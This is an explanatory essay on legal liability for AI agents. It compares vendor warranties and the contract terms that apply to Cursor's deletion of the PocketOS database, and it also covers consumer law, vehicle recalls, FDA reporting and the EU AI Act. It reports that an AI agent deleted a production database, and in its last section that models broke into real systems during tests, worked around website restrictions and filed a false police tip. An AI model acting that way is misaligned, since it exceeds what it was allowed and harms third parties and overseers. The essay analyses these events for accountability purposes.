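The contracts that AI companies offered in 2025 and 2026 differ in what they promise about performance. Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, has one contract for people who accept terms on a web page and another for businesses that place orders. The first, its *Terms of Service*, supplies the product "as is" and promises nothing about how it will perform. The second, its *Master Services Agreement*, promises that the service "will perform substantially in accordance with the Documentation". *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 30 November that Cursor had been renamed Grok Build, and the *Master Services Agreement* still contained the promise after the change.

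OpenAI similarly warrants in its Services Agreement of May 2025 that its services will conform "in all material respects with the Documentation". Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* contain no such warranty. Anthropic warrants that it has the authority to make the contract, and supplies its services and their outputs "as is".

| Agreement | Promise about performance | Lost data | Cap on liability | Exception for gross negligence |
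| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anysphere, click-through terms | None | Not named, but indirect losses excluded | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | None |
| Anysphere, business agreement | Substantially matches the documentation | Excluded, even if direct | 12 months' fees | For the cap only |
| OpenAI, business agreement | Matches the documentation in all material respects | Not named, but indirect losses excluded | 12 months' fees | For the cap and the exclusion |
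| Anthropic, business terms | None | Excluded as an indirect loss | 12 months' fees | None |

The last column could matter a great deal after a data deletion. Under Anysphere's business agreement, the liability cap doesn't apply if a customer proves gross negligence, but the customer still can't recover for lost data unless the law overrides that exclusion. Neither limit applies to an OpenAI customer who proves gross negligence.

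In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball observes that courts threw out similar disclaimers for physical products decades ago, but that software vendors still rely on them and customers have little power to negotiate.

### Can a wrong output breach a promise to match the documentation?

A documentation warranty requires the product to match its description. The buyer's own needs and hopes matter only if the description mentions them. If a vendor's manual states that outputs may be wrong, a wrong output seems to match the description.

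The definitions in these contracts strengthen that argument. OpenAI's warranty covers its "Services", but it defines outputs separately, as part of the customer's content, and disclaims any warranty that this content will be accurate. On this reading, OpenAI promises that the services will run as described and leaves the customer to judge the outputs. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, apparently an older text, went further and made the disclaimer of accuracy prevail over "anything to the contrary".

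It would be odd, however, if one sentence warning of errors permitted an unlimited number of them. If a manual describes an agent as able to edit files and run tests, an agent that failed at this nine times in ten wouldn't match the manual, even if the manual also warned of mistakes. A high enough rate of wrong answers should therefore breach the warranty, although a single wrong answer almost certainly doesn't. The contracts don't specify that rate, so a court would have to infer it from the rest of the documentation.

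The wording of each statement in the manual therefore matters more than the general warning. The statement that Cursor's guardrails "can stop" destructive commands is accurate even if they stop only some of them. A statement that Plan Mode is read-only until the user approves a plan is much firmer, and a single file edit by the agent before approval contradicts it.

"Material" and "substantially" are also ambiguous because they don't separate how often a product departs from its description and how much harm the departure does. A misplaced comma in every file is frequent but trivial, while the loss of a production database may happen only once during the contract and still do serious harm. A vendor would argue that a product substantially conforms if it behaves as described in 9,999 sessions out of 10,000. The customer would reply that a single failure can do enough harm that the product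 does not substantially conform.

The definition of documentation can also decide the case. Anysphere limits the term to manuals, guides and technical documentation that it makes available to the customer. OpenAI includes whatever documentation it "otherwise makes publicly available", which might extend to its behaviour document or a system card. A behaviour document mostly sets out aims, so it adds little to a customer's claim. But if a system card gives a measured violation rate and the model breaks instructions ten times as often under the same conditions, the customer can cite that specific figure.

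A dangerous product can also satisfy a documentation warranty if its manual describes its behavior accurately. If Railway had given such a warranty, its API's immediate deletions would have complied, because the documentation described them.

### Cursor's terms and the deleted database

The version of Cursor's click-through terms that applied on 24 April 2026, the day of the deletion, took effect on 13 January. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, found the same version in place on 29 April. A small company like PocketOS probably accepted those terms instead of ordering under the business agreement, though Crane could have signed either.

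Under the January version, users were responsible for evaluating the agent's suggestions and assumed all the risk of code that the agent executed without review. Cursor had already added the warning about wrong outputs on 19 June 2025, along with a statement that users bear the risk of relying on suggestions (Schneider, 2025, *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*).

The clause on automatic execution is the most damaging to Crane's case. Its later wording, which is probably close to the January text, applies to customers who enable a feature that runs code "without manual review or confirmation", and lists data loss among the risks they accept. If PocketOS had switched that feature on, the clause describes the deletion almost exactly. If it hadn't, and the agent ran the command anyway, a coded control failed and the clause doesn't apply. Crane would still face the "as is"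 disclaimer, but he would have a much better argument that Cursor was grossly negligent or had misdescribed its product.

Public opinion largely agreed with this allocation of risk. Baba Aissa (2026) reported in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* that Crane blamed Cursor and Claude Opus, among others, but that much of the internet blamed him.

The cap would make even a successful claim worth very little. A hypothetical team paying $60 a month could recover at most six months of fees, or $360, for a weekend without bookings. The six-month limit comes from the terms as they stood after August 2026. The January version probably had the same cap, since ConductAtlas doesn't list it among the main clauses that changed.

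Anysphere did change where customers can sue. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) shows that the terms of 13 August replaced arbitration with lawsuits in two Texas counties and set deadlines of one year for federal claims and two years for state claims. The new clause applies to disputes regardless of when the conduct occurred, and Anysphere treats continued use as acceptance. If PocketOS kept using Cursor after August, Anysphere could argue that any suit over the April deletion must now be brought in Texas, and that a state-law claim expires in April 2028. Courts don't always let a company change the terms for a dispute that has already arisen. Anysphere's business agreement is inconsistent on this point, because another clause exempts earlier disputes from most updates.

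Under the business agreement, Crane would at least have a warranty to rely on. He would have to show that the deletion departed substantially from the documentation, and the words "can stop" are a weak basis for that. Even if he succeeded, he could not recover for the lost data, his main loss, because the agreement excludes it. If Anysphere failed to cure a material breach within 30 days, he could end the contract and recover any prepaid fees for the unused period.

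Anysphere's business agreement makes customers responsible for backing up "Customer Data" and rules out liability for its destruction. This clause is of limited help to Anysphere because the company defines Customer Data as data the customer submits to the service, and PocketOS kept its bookings at Railway.

Anthropic is better protected than Crane might expect. The business agreement extends its disclaimer to the companies that supply Cursor's AI models. Anthropic's terms also require its business customers to pass on a warning that factual statements in outputs may be false. That warning concerns facts, so nobody would learn from it that an agent might use a stray token.

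### Consumer contracts

A person who uses the same agent for a hobby has rights that these terms can't remove. *Directive (EU) 2019/770*, on contracts for digital content and digital services, has applied since January 2022. It covers consumers who pay money and, in most cases, those who provide personal data instead.

Under the Directive, the service has to match the contract. It also has to meet an objective standard, which requires it to be fit for the purposes for which people normally use such services and to have the qualities and performance that consumers can reasonably expect. Advertising counts towards those expectations. A trader can depart from the objective standard only if it tells the consumer specifically which characteristic falls short and the consumer accepts this expressly and separately. A sentence about errors in the middle of Cursor's terms wouldn't meet that requirement.

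The trader may not need the consumer's acceptance. If every coding agent makes occasional errors, such errors are normal for the type and there is no shortfall to accept. The dispute would then be about whether this agent failed more often, or more dangerously, than a consumer could reasonably expect. For a service supplied continuously, the trader has the burden of proving that it conformed while the contract ran, which helps consumers because the trader holds the records.

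The Directive's main remedies are less useful after a deletion. The consumer can ask the trader to bring the service into conformity, then reduce the price or end the contract, but none of this restores lost photographs. National law decides whether the consumer gets damages. A consumer who has paid can't end the contract over a minor lack of conformity. The trader has to prove that it was minor, which again raises the question of whether a severe but very rare event is a small departure or a large one.

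The United Kingdom's Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires paid digital content to be of satisfactory quality, fit for any purpose the consumer has made known, and as described. Traders can't exclude these rights. Satisfactory quality can include freedom from minor defects, but according to the government's explanatory notes, bugs are normal in complex games and software, so a reasonable person might not expect perfection. The court reasoned similarly in *Saphena*, though that dispute was between two businesses.

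The Act also requires the trader to repair the damage or pay compensation if digital content damages the consumer's device or other digital content, and reasonable care and skill would have prevented damage of that kind. Deleted photographs would count as damage. The consumer has to show what reasonable care would have achieved, so the argument would largely resemble one in a negligence case. A hosted agent might also count as a service, which the Act requires the trader to provide with reasonable care and skill.

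Neither law would help PocketOS, which is a business.

### Promising a violation rate

A vendor could avoid many of these arguments by promising a number. Customers already take vendors to court over numbers. Law360's *Anthropic Lied About Pricier Plans, Claude Max Users Say* describes a proposed class action in which subscribers allege that plans advertised as "5x" and "20x" gave them far less usage than that. In another, according to Law360's *Perplexity AI Limits Research Tool's Functions, Users Claim*, users accuse Perplexity of sharply cutting its services in the middle of fixed-term subscriptions. Usage is much easier to count than broken instructions, but a violation rate isn't impossible to write into a contract. A first draft might read:

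> In each calendar quarter, the agent will destroy stored data without the user's request or approval in no more than 1 in 10,000 covered sessions. A covered session is one in which the agent has permission to delete data, at the vendor's recommended settings. An independent reviewer will determine the rate from session logs. If the rate exceeds the limit, the vendor will refund 25% of the quarter's fees.

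Covered sessions include only those in which the agent can delete something, so the vendor can't lower the deletion rate by adding sessions that carry no such risk. Without this restriction, if an agent caused 100 deletions in a million sessions, adding another million sessions of one-line autocompletion would halve its rate without making anyone safer. However, most customers change some settings, so the vendor could use the "recommended settings" requirement to exclude their sessions. The contract should list which changes exclude a session.

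The draft doesn't settle whose sessions count. Suppose it means each customer's own, and a customer runs 2,000 covered sessions in a quarter. The chance of at least one deletion is

$$1 - (1 - r)^{2000}$$

where $r$ is the agent's true rate. The results for an agent that keeps the promise and one that is ten times worse are:

| True rate | Chance of at least one deletion | Chance of at least two |
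| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | 18% | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 86% | 59% |

One deletion therefore proves little about the true rate. If the customer has to show a breach with reasonable statistical confidence, it needs two deletions, and an agent ten times worse than promised would produce fewer than two 41% of the time. The contract could instead use the observed rate, as hosting companies do when they promise that a service will be available 99.9% of the time. But one deletion in 2,000 sessions is five times the limit, so every deletion would be a breach. Each quarter, a vendor whose agent was as good as promised would still owe refunds to 18% of customers with that many sessions. The choice between the true and the observed rate determines whether the customer or the vendor bears the risk of bad luck.

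Counting all customers together makes the measured deletion rate far more reliable. Over 10 million sessions, the warranty allows 1,000 deletions. If the agent caused 900, the vendor would have kept the warranty even though 900 customers had lost data.

Measurement adds its own errors. Nobody can read 10 million logs, so the reviewer would probably use a grader model to find suspicious sessions. If the grader wrongly flags 1 normal session in 1,000, it will produce about 10,000 false alarms alongside the 1,000 real deletions. People would have to check the flagged sessions, and the vendor would have to let them see its customers' logs. Anysphere's terms also allow customers to publish their own measurements only if they include all the information others need to replicate the test, which is difficult when the session logs are private.

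The draft's remedy is weakest when the customer's losses are largest. It counts a deleted scratch file and a deleted booking system as one violation each, so the violation rate could fall while the damage rose. The 25% refund is also the same whether the customer lost everything or nothing. It is therefore a useful discount for a worse agent, but it doesn't compensate customers for their losses.

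Full compensation would also add to the price of each session. If the average deletion costs a customer $20,000 and there is one deletion per 10,000 sessions, a vendor could charge an extra $2 per session and pay for every loss, as an insurer would. Hyperdimensional proposes something similar, in which AI systems negotiate a contract for each customer and set the terms by risk, so that a florist gets more generous cover than a hospital. The proposal would also shield AI companies from tort claims. That would leave people outside the contract, like the car renters in the PocketOS case, worse off unless the contract provided for them as well.

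A more practical contract would combine a violation rate for the model with unconditional promises about the software around it. A vendor can promise that the program will hold any destructive command until the user confirms it, because engineers can test that code in the ordinary way, but it can't honestly promise that the model will never issue such a command. Railway could promise that a volume deleted through its API stays recoverable for 48 hours. A single failure would breach either promise, so the customer wouldn't need to know the model's violation rate.

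## When failures must be recalled or reported

Safety regulators are usually less concerned with compensating a customer who sues over a broken promise than with whether the same failure will hurt other people. They can make a company report a failure or repair every unit without deciding who owes money to whom. No US agency has a recall system built for coding agents, but US rules for cars and medical devices already cover products that contain AI, and the EU has reporting rules for AI itself.

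### A significant number of broken wheels

Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, a manufacturer that finds a safety-related defect in its vehicles must notify the owners. Since 1974, it has generally had to repair the defect for free. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) enforces the Act and can order a recall if the manufacturer refuses.

The leading case on what counts as a defect concerns pickup trucks that General Motors (GM) sold in the early 1960s. About 200,000 of them had a type of wheel that sometimes failed suddenly. GM said that owners had overloaded their trucks, often with campers, and that a wheel wasn't defective if it held up within the weight limits in the owner's manual.

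The federal appeals court in Washington rejected this defence. Leventhal (1975), in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation*, held that a component is defective if it is "subject to a significant number of failures in normal operation". Normal operation includes any abuse that the maker could reasonably foresee, and GM's own lawyer had said that everybody knows trucks are overloaded on occasion. The lower court had held that a large number of failures was a defect whatever the cause. Leventhal thought that went too far, because nobody can make brakes that never wear out, and a maker should be able to prove that owners had abused the product in ways it couldn't foresee. The court sent the case back for a trial on that point without deciding whether the wheels were defective.

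A "significant" number of failures means only more than a trivial number. The government had sworn statements from 160 owners reporting 436 failures, and a statistician estimated that it could have documented 1,503. Even the higher figure is less than 0.2% of the about 810,000 wheels of this type that GM had fitted, but Leventhal considered the number clearly significant. In other cases, significance depends on the part's failure rate, the failure rates of comparable parts, and how much the part matters to safety.

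NHTSA's (2016) non-binding guidance on automated driving added the severity of the harm to this list. The defect must also pose an unreasonable risk, and very few injuries are needed to show this when the hazard is grave enough. NHTSA cites a 1977 case about carburettors that could cause engine fires, in which the court thought even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries was too many.

The government can show that a part is defective from its performance record alone, without explaining why it fails. This helps when the part is a neural network, whose failures can be hard to explain. If engineers do know the cause of a software hazard, NHTSA considers the software defective even if nothing has yet gone wrong on the road. AI developers are often between these two cases, since their tests show how often a model misbehaves but not why. NHTSA accepts that manufacturers needn't build vehicles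 that "never fail", but it doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate.

### Waymo and the school buses

US law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, though the details vary by state. In the autumn of 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped for such buses but drove on too early. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the error to a software release that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The software included a feature that kept the cars from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. After the release, it sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and moved the car out of the way.

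A safety engineer would probably call this a functional insufficiency, because nothing had broken, but Waymo reported it as a defect for the purposes of the Safety Act. The recall covered 3,067 driving systems, and Waymo estimated that 100% of them had the defect. Presumably most of those cars had never passed a school bus illegally, but they all had software that could make them do it, which was enough for a recall. The defect in this recall was therefore the shared tendency, and each illegal pass was evidence of it.

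Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the behaviour and no collisions. When NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2025, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. The company had broadly deployed the faulty release in mid-September and finished replacing it on 17 November, so the fleet covered roughly 18 million miles in between, or 1.5 million miles per citation. Violations per stopped school bus would be a more useful measure, because most of those miles didn't include one, but that figure isn't public. The citation count also excludes any violation that no camera or police officer recorded.

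The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 school bus violations by Waymo cars. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The district complained that five of the 19 happened after Waymo's letter of 5 November reassuring it about software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Waymo only began installing the fix that day, so some of the cars in those five incidents may still have had the old software.

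That explanation doesn't work for a violation on 12 January 2026, described in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (National Transportation Safety Board, 2026). The Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. The Board is still investigating, and its findings are preliminary.

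The car's software sent a sensible query to a person, who answered it wrongly. That human error doesn't necessarily help Waymo's case. Under the GM decision, a manufacturer has to allow for foreseeable mistakes by its customers, and it would be strange to expect less when the mistake comes from the manufacturer's own support system. A coding agent that requests confirmation before deleting something has the same weakness, since the person who answers may have less information about the situation than the agent.

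On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. NHTSA hasn't found that the fix failed, and it keeps the total number of incidents confidential. The later incidents may have other causes, as the one in January apparently did.

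It is also hard to show that a fix like this one has worked. Anyone can check that a garage has replaced a cracked wheel. Waymo can prove that every car has the new software, but it is harder to prove that the cars now wait for school buses. By the rule of three, the fleet would have to handle about 30,000 stopped buses without a violation to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. Simulations can supply some of that evidence if they resemble real streets closely enough.

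Waymo's later *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars that might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on a fast road. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns cars that might drive into freeway construction zones at speed, partly because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. In the school bus problem, likewise, a reasonable aim outweighed a more important one.

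### Whether an update concedes a defect

Waymo decided on 30 October 2025 to send out the fix but did not decide to conduct a recall until 2 December. In between, its safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The update therefore didn't commit Waymo to calling the behaviour a defect, and companies often change their software for reasons unrelated to safety.

Michigan Public (2025) reported that Waymo planned a "voluntary" recall, but this means only that NHTSA hadn't ordered one. A manufacturer must file when it determines that its vehicles have a safety-related defect or break a federal safety standard. Waymo's filing didn't name a standard, so it was reporting a defect. Leventhal mentions an NHTSA rule against customer notices that state or imply "that the problem is not a defect". Waymo had no customers to notify because it owned all the affected cars.

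A recall doesn't decide a lawsuit. Leventhal described the Safety Act as a preventive measure supplementing product liability and negligence law, and held that findings of fault in damages cases don't control what "defect" means in the Act. Findings under the Act shouldn't control damages cases either, so an injured person would still have to show that the defect existed in the car that hit them and caused the injury. In federal courts, the rules of evidence generally prevent claimants from using a later repair to prove that a product was defective, though they can use it to show that a safer design was feasible if the manufacturer denies this. Courts have disagreed about whether the same rule excludes recall notices.

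This arrangement makes sense for software. If every update counted as an admission, a developer that found a dangerous tendency in its agent would have a reason to delay fixing it. Railway could add its 48-hour delay without conceding anything about the earlier version of its API.

### Medical devices and the claims on their labels

Medical device law comes closer to accepting a stated error rate. The Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) regulation 21 CFR 803.3 defines a malfunction as a device's failure to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. Those specifications include "all claims made in the labeling for the device", so a manufacturer can't hold its device to a weaker internal standard than the one its labeling gives doctors.

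Suppose the label of a program that looks for tumours in scans gives its sensitivity as 95%, which means that it finds 95 of every 100 tumours and misses five. A single miss is consistent with the label, so it is not a malfunction under the first half of the definition. The second half leaves some room for argument, since the program's purpose is to find tumours, but counting every miss as a malfunction would make the published sensitivity almost meaningless.

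The manufacturer may have to report the missed tumour anyway. It must report when it receives information that reasonably suggests its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, whether or not the device malfunctioned. If a patient's cancer spread because a doctor relied on the program, the miss is probably reportable. A malfunction that hurt nobody is reportable only if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. The stated error rate therefore matters most for near misses, such as a tumour that the program missed but a radiologist caught.

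The FDA can ask for more, as it did during the Covid-19 pandemic, when it told laboratories in its emergency authorisations to report suspected false results as well as significant deviations from a test's established performance. One false negative is weak evidence about a test, but a regulator that receives reports of all of them can see when there are too many.

A hospital can do the same on a smaller scale. If the device misses 12 of the next 100 confirmed tumours, the hospital has good evidence that it doesn't meet its label there, because a device with 95% sensitivity would miss 12 or more only about 0.4% of the time. No single miss would have shown this. However, hospitals often learn about a missed tumour months later or never, so they may not be able to count the misses.

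The average can also hide a fault. The program might find 98% of tumours in images from most scanners but only 60% in images from one older model. Its overall sensitivity could still be 95%, but a hospital with the older scanner would have an unsafe device.

Problems of this kind seem to be common. *More than algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) analysed 266 safety events reported to the FDA about devices using machine learning. Problems with the data going into the device contributed to 82% of them. Only 7% involved the way people used the device, but those were about four times as likely to cause harm.

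The reports are often too vague to classify. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) reviewed 429 of them in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*. They judged that 108 were potentially related to AI and that 148 had too little information to tell. A reporter typically describes what happened to one patient, but an investigator would need the input, the software version and the results for similar patients. Neither study can give an error rate, because the database doesn't record how often people used the devices without trouble.

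Unlike a vehicle recall, a report to the FDA isn't an admission. The regulations explicitly allow a manufacturer to submit one without conceding that the device caused or contributed to the event. This probably encourages manufacturers to report doubtful cases.

### Serious incidents under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Because the definition covers incidents as well as malfunctions, a provider can't avoid reporting a death by showing that its system performed within its specification.

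The European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 confirms that the reporting duty covers indirect harm, such as when a doctor gives the wrong treatment after relying on an AI system that misread a medical image. The provider must report once it has established a causal link, or the reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, but it is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure.

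These deadlines are for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or in medical devices. The original start date was 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The European Parliament and the Council both backed starting the high-risk rules on 2 December 2027 for most uses the Act lists, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate.

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025. The Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

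The PocketOS deletion probably wouldn't have been a serious incident even if it had happened in Europe. Nobody was hurt, a car-rental booking system isn't critical infrastructure, and Railway restored the data. If the data had been lost for good, the answer would depend on whether a company's database is property and whether losing it is serious harm, not on whether Cursor's agent had malfunctioned.

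### Models that got out of their tests

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during safety tests. Anthropic reported four such incidents and examined them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Its models were taking part in hacking exercises in a test environment that someone had mistakenly connected to the internet, and they had been told that everything around them was simulated. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed a similar incident, and The Indian Express reported one at Google in September.

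Anthropic blamed both the misconfiguration, which gave the models access to real systems, and the models' own behaviour. It judged that behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

An engineer can correct the misconfiguration, but Anthropic can only try to make the model's recklessness rarer. Either a closed network or a more careful model would have prevented the harm, so it makes little sense to ask which was the real cause. The same is true of the token and the agent at PocketOS. The test incidents are harder to classify in one respect, because the models had been asked to break into systems and appeared to be following their instructions. Anthropic still counted the behaviour as a failure, so its standard must require models to notice when an instruction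 rests on a false assumption.

Anthropic disclosed further cases on 9 October. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case, a model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. The police site marked the tip as spam, so it did little harm, but Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A reporting deadline that starts when the company becomes aware of an incident doesn't help much if the company doesn't monitor for incidents.

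In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly sought documents about safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News in October. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The agency is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices, so it doesn't have to decide whether a model was defective, and neither do the states suing OpenAI. It has announced no finding. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that a bipartisan group of senators wants the makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when those models are misused.

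By mid-October, the European Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The Commission may first have to establish that the AI Act applies. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the incidents.

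The exemption doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions. But the Act defines this as testing to gather data outside a laboratory or simulation, which suggests that it must be intentional. Anthropic meant to run a simulation and reached the real world by accident. On that reading, a developer that planned a test on live systems would have to follow the Act, while one that connected its test to the internet by mistake might not. The Commission has a better argument if the model was already on sale at the time of the test, because the exemption covers only what happens before a model goes on sale.
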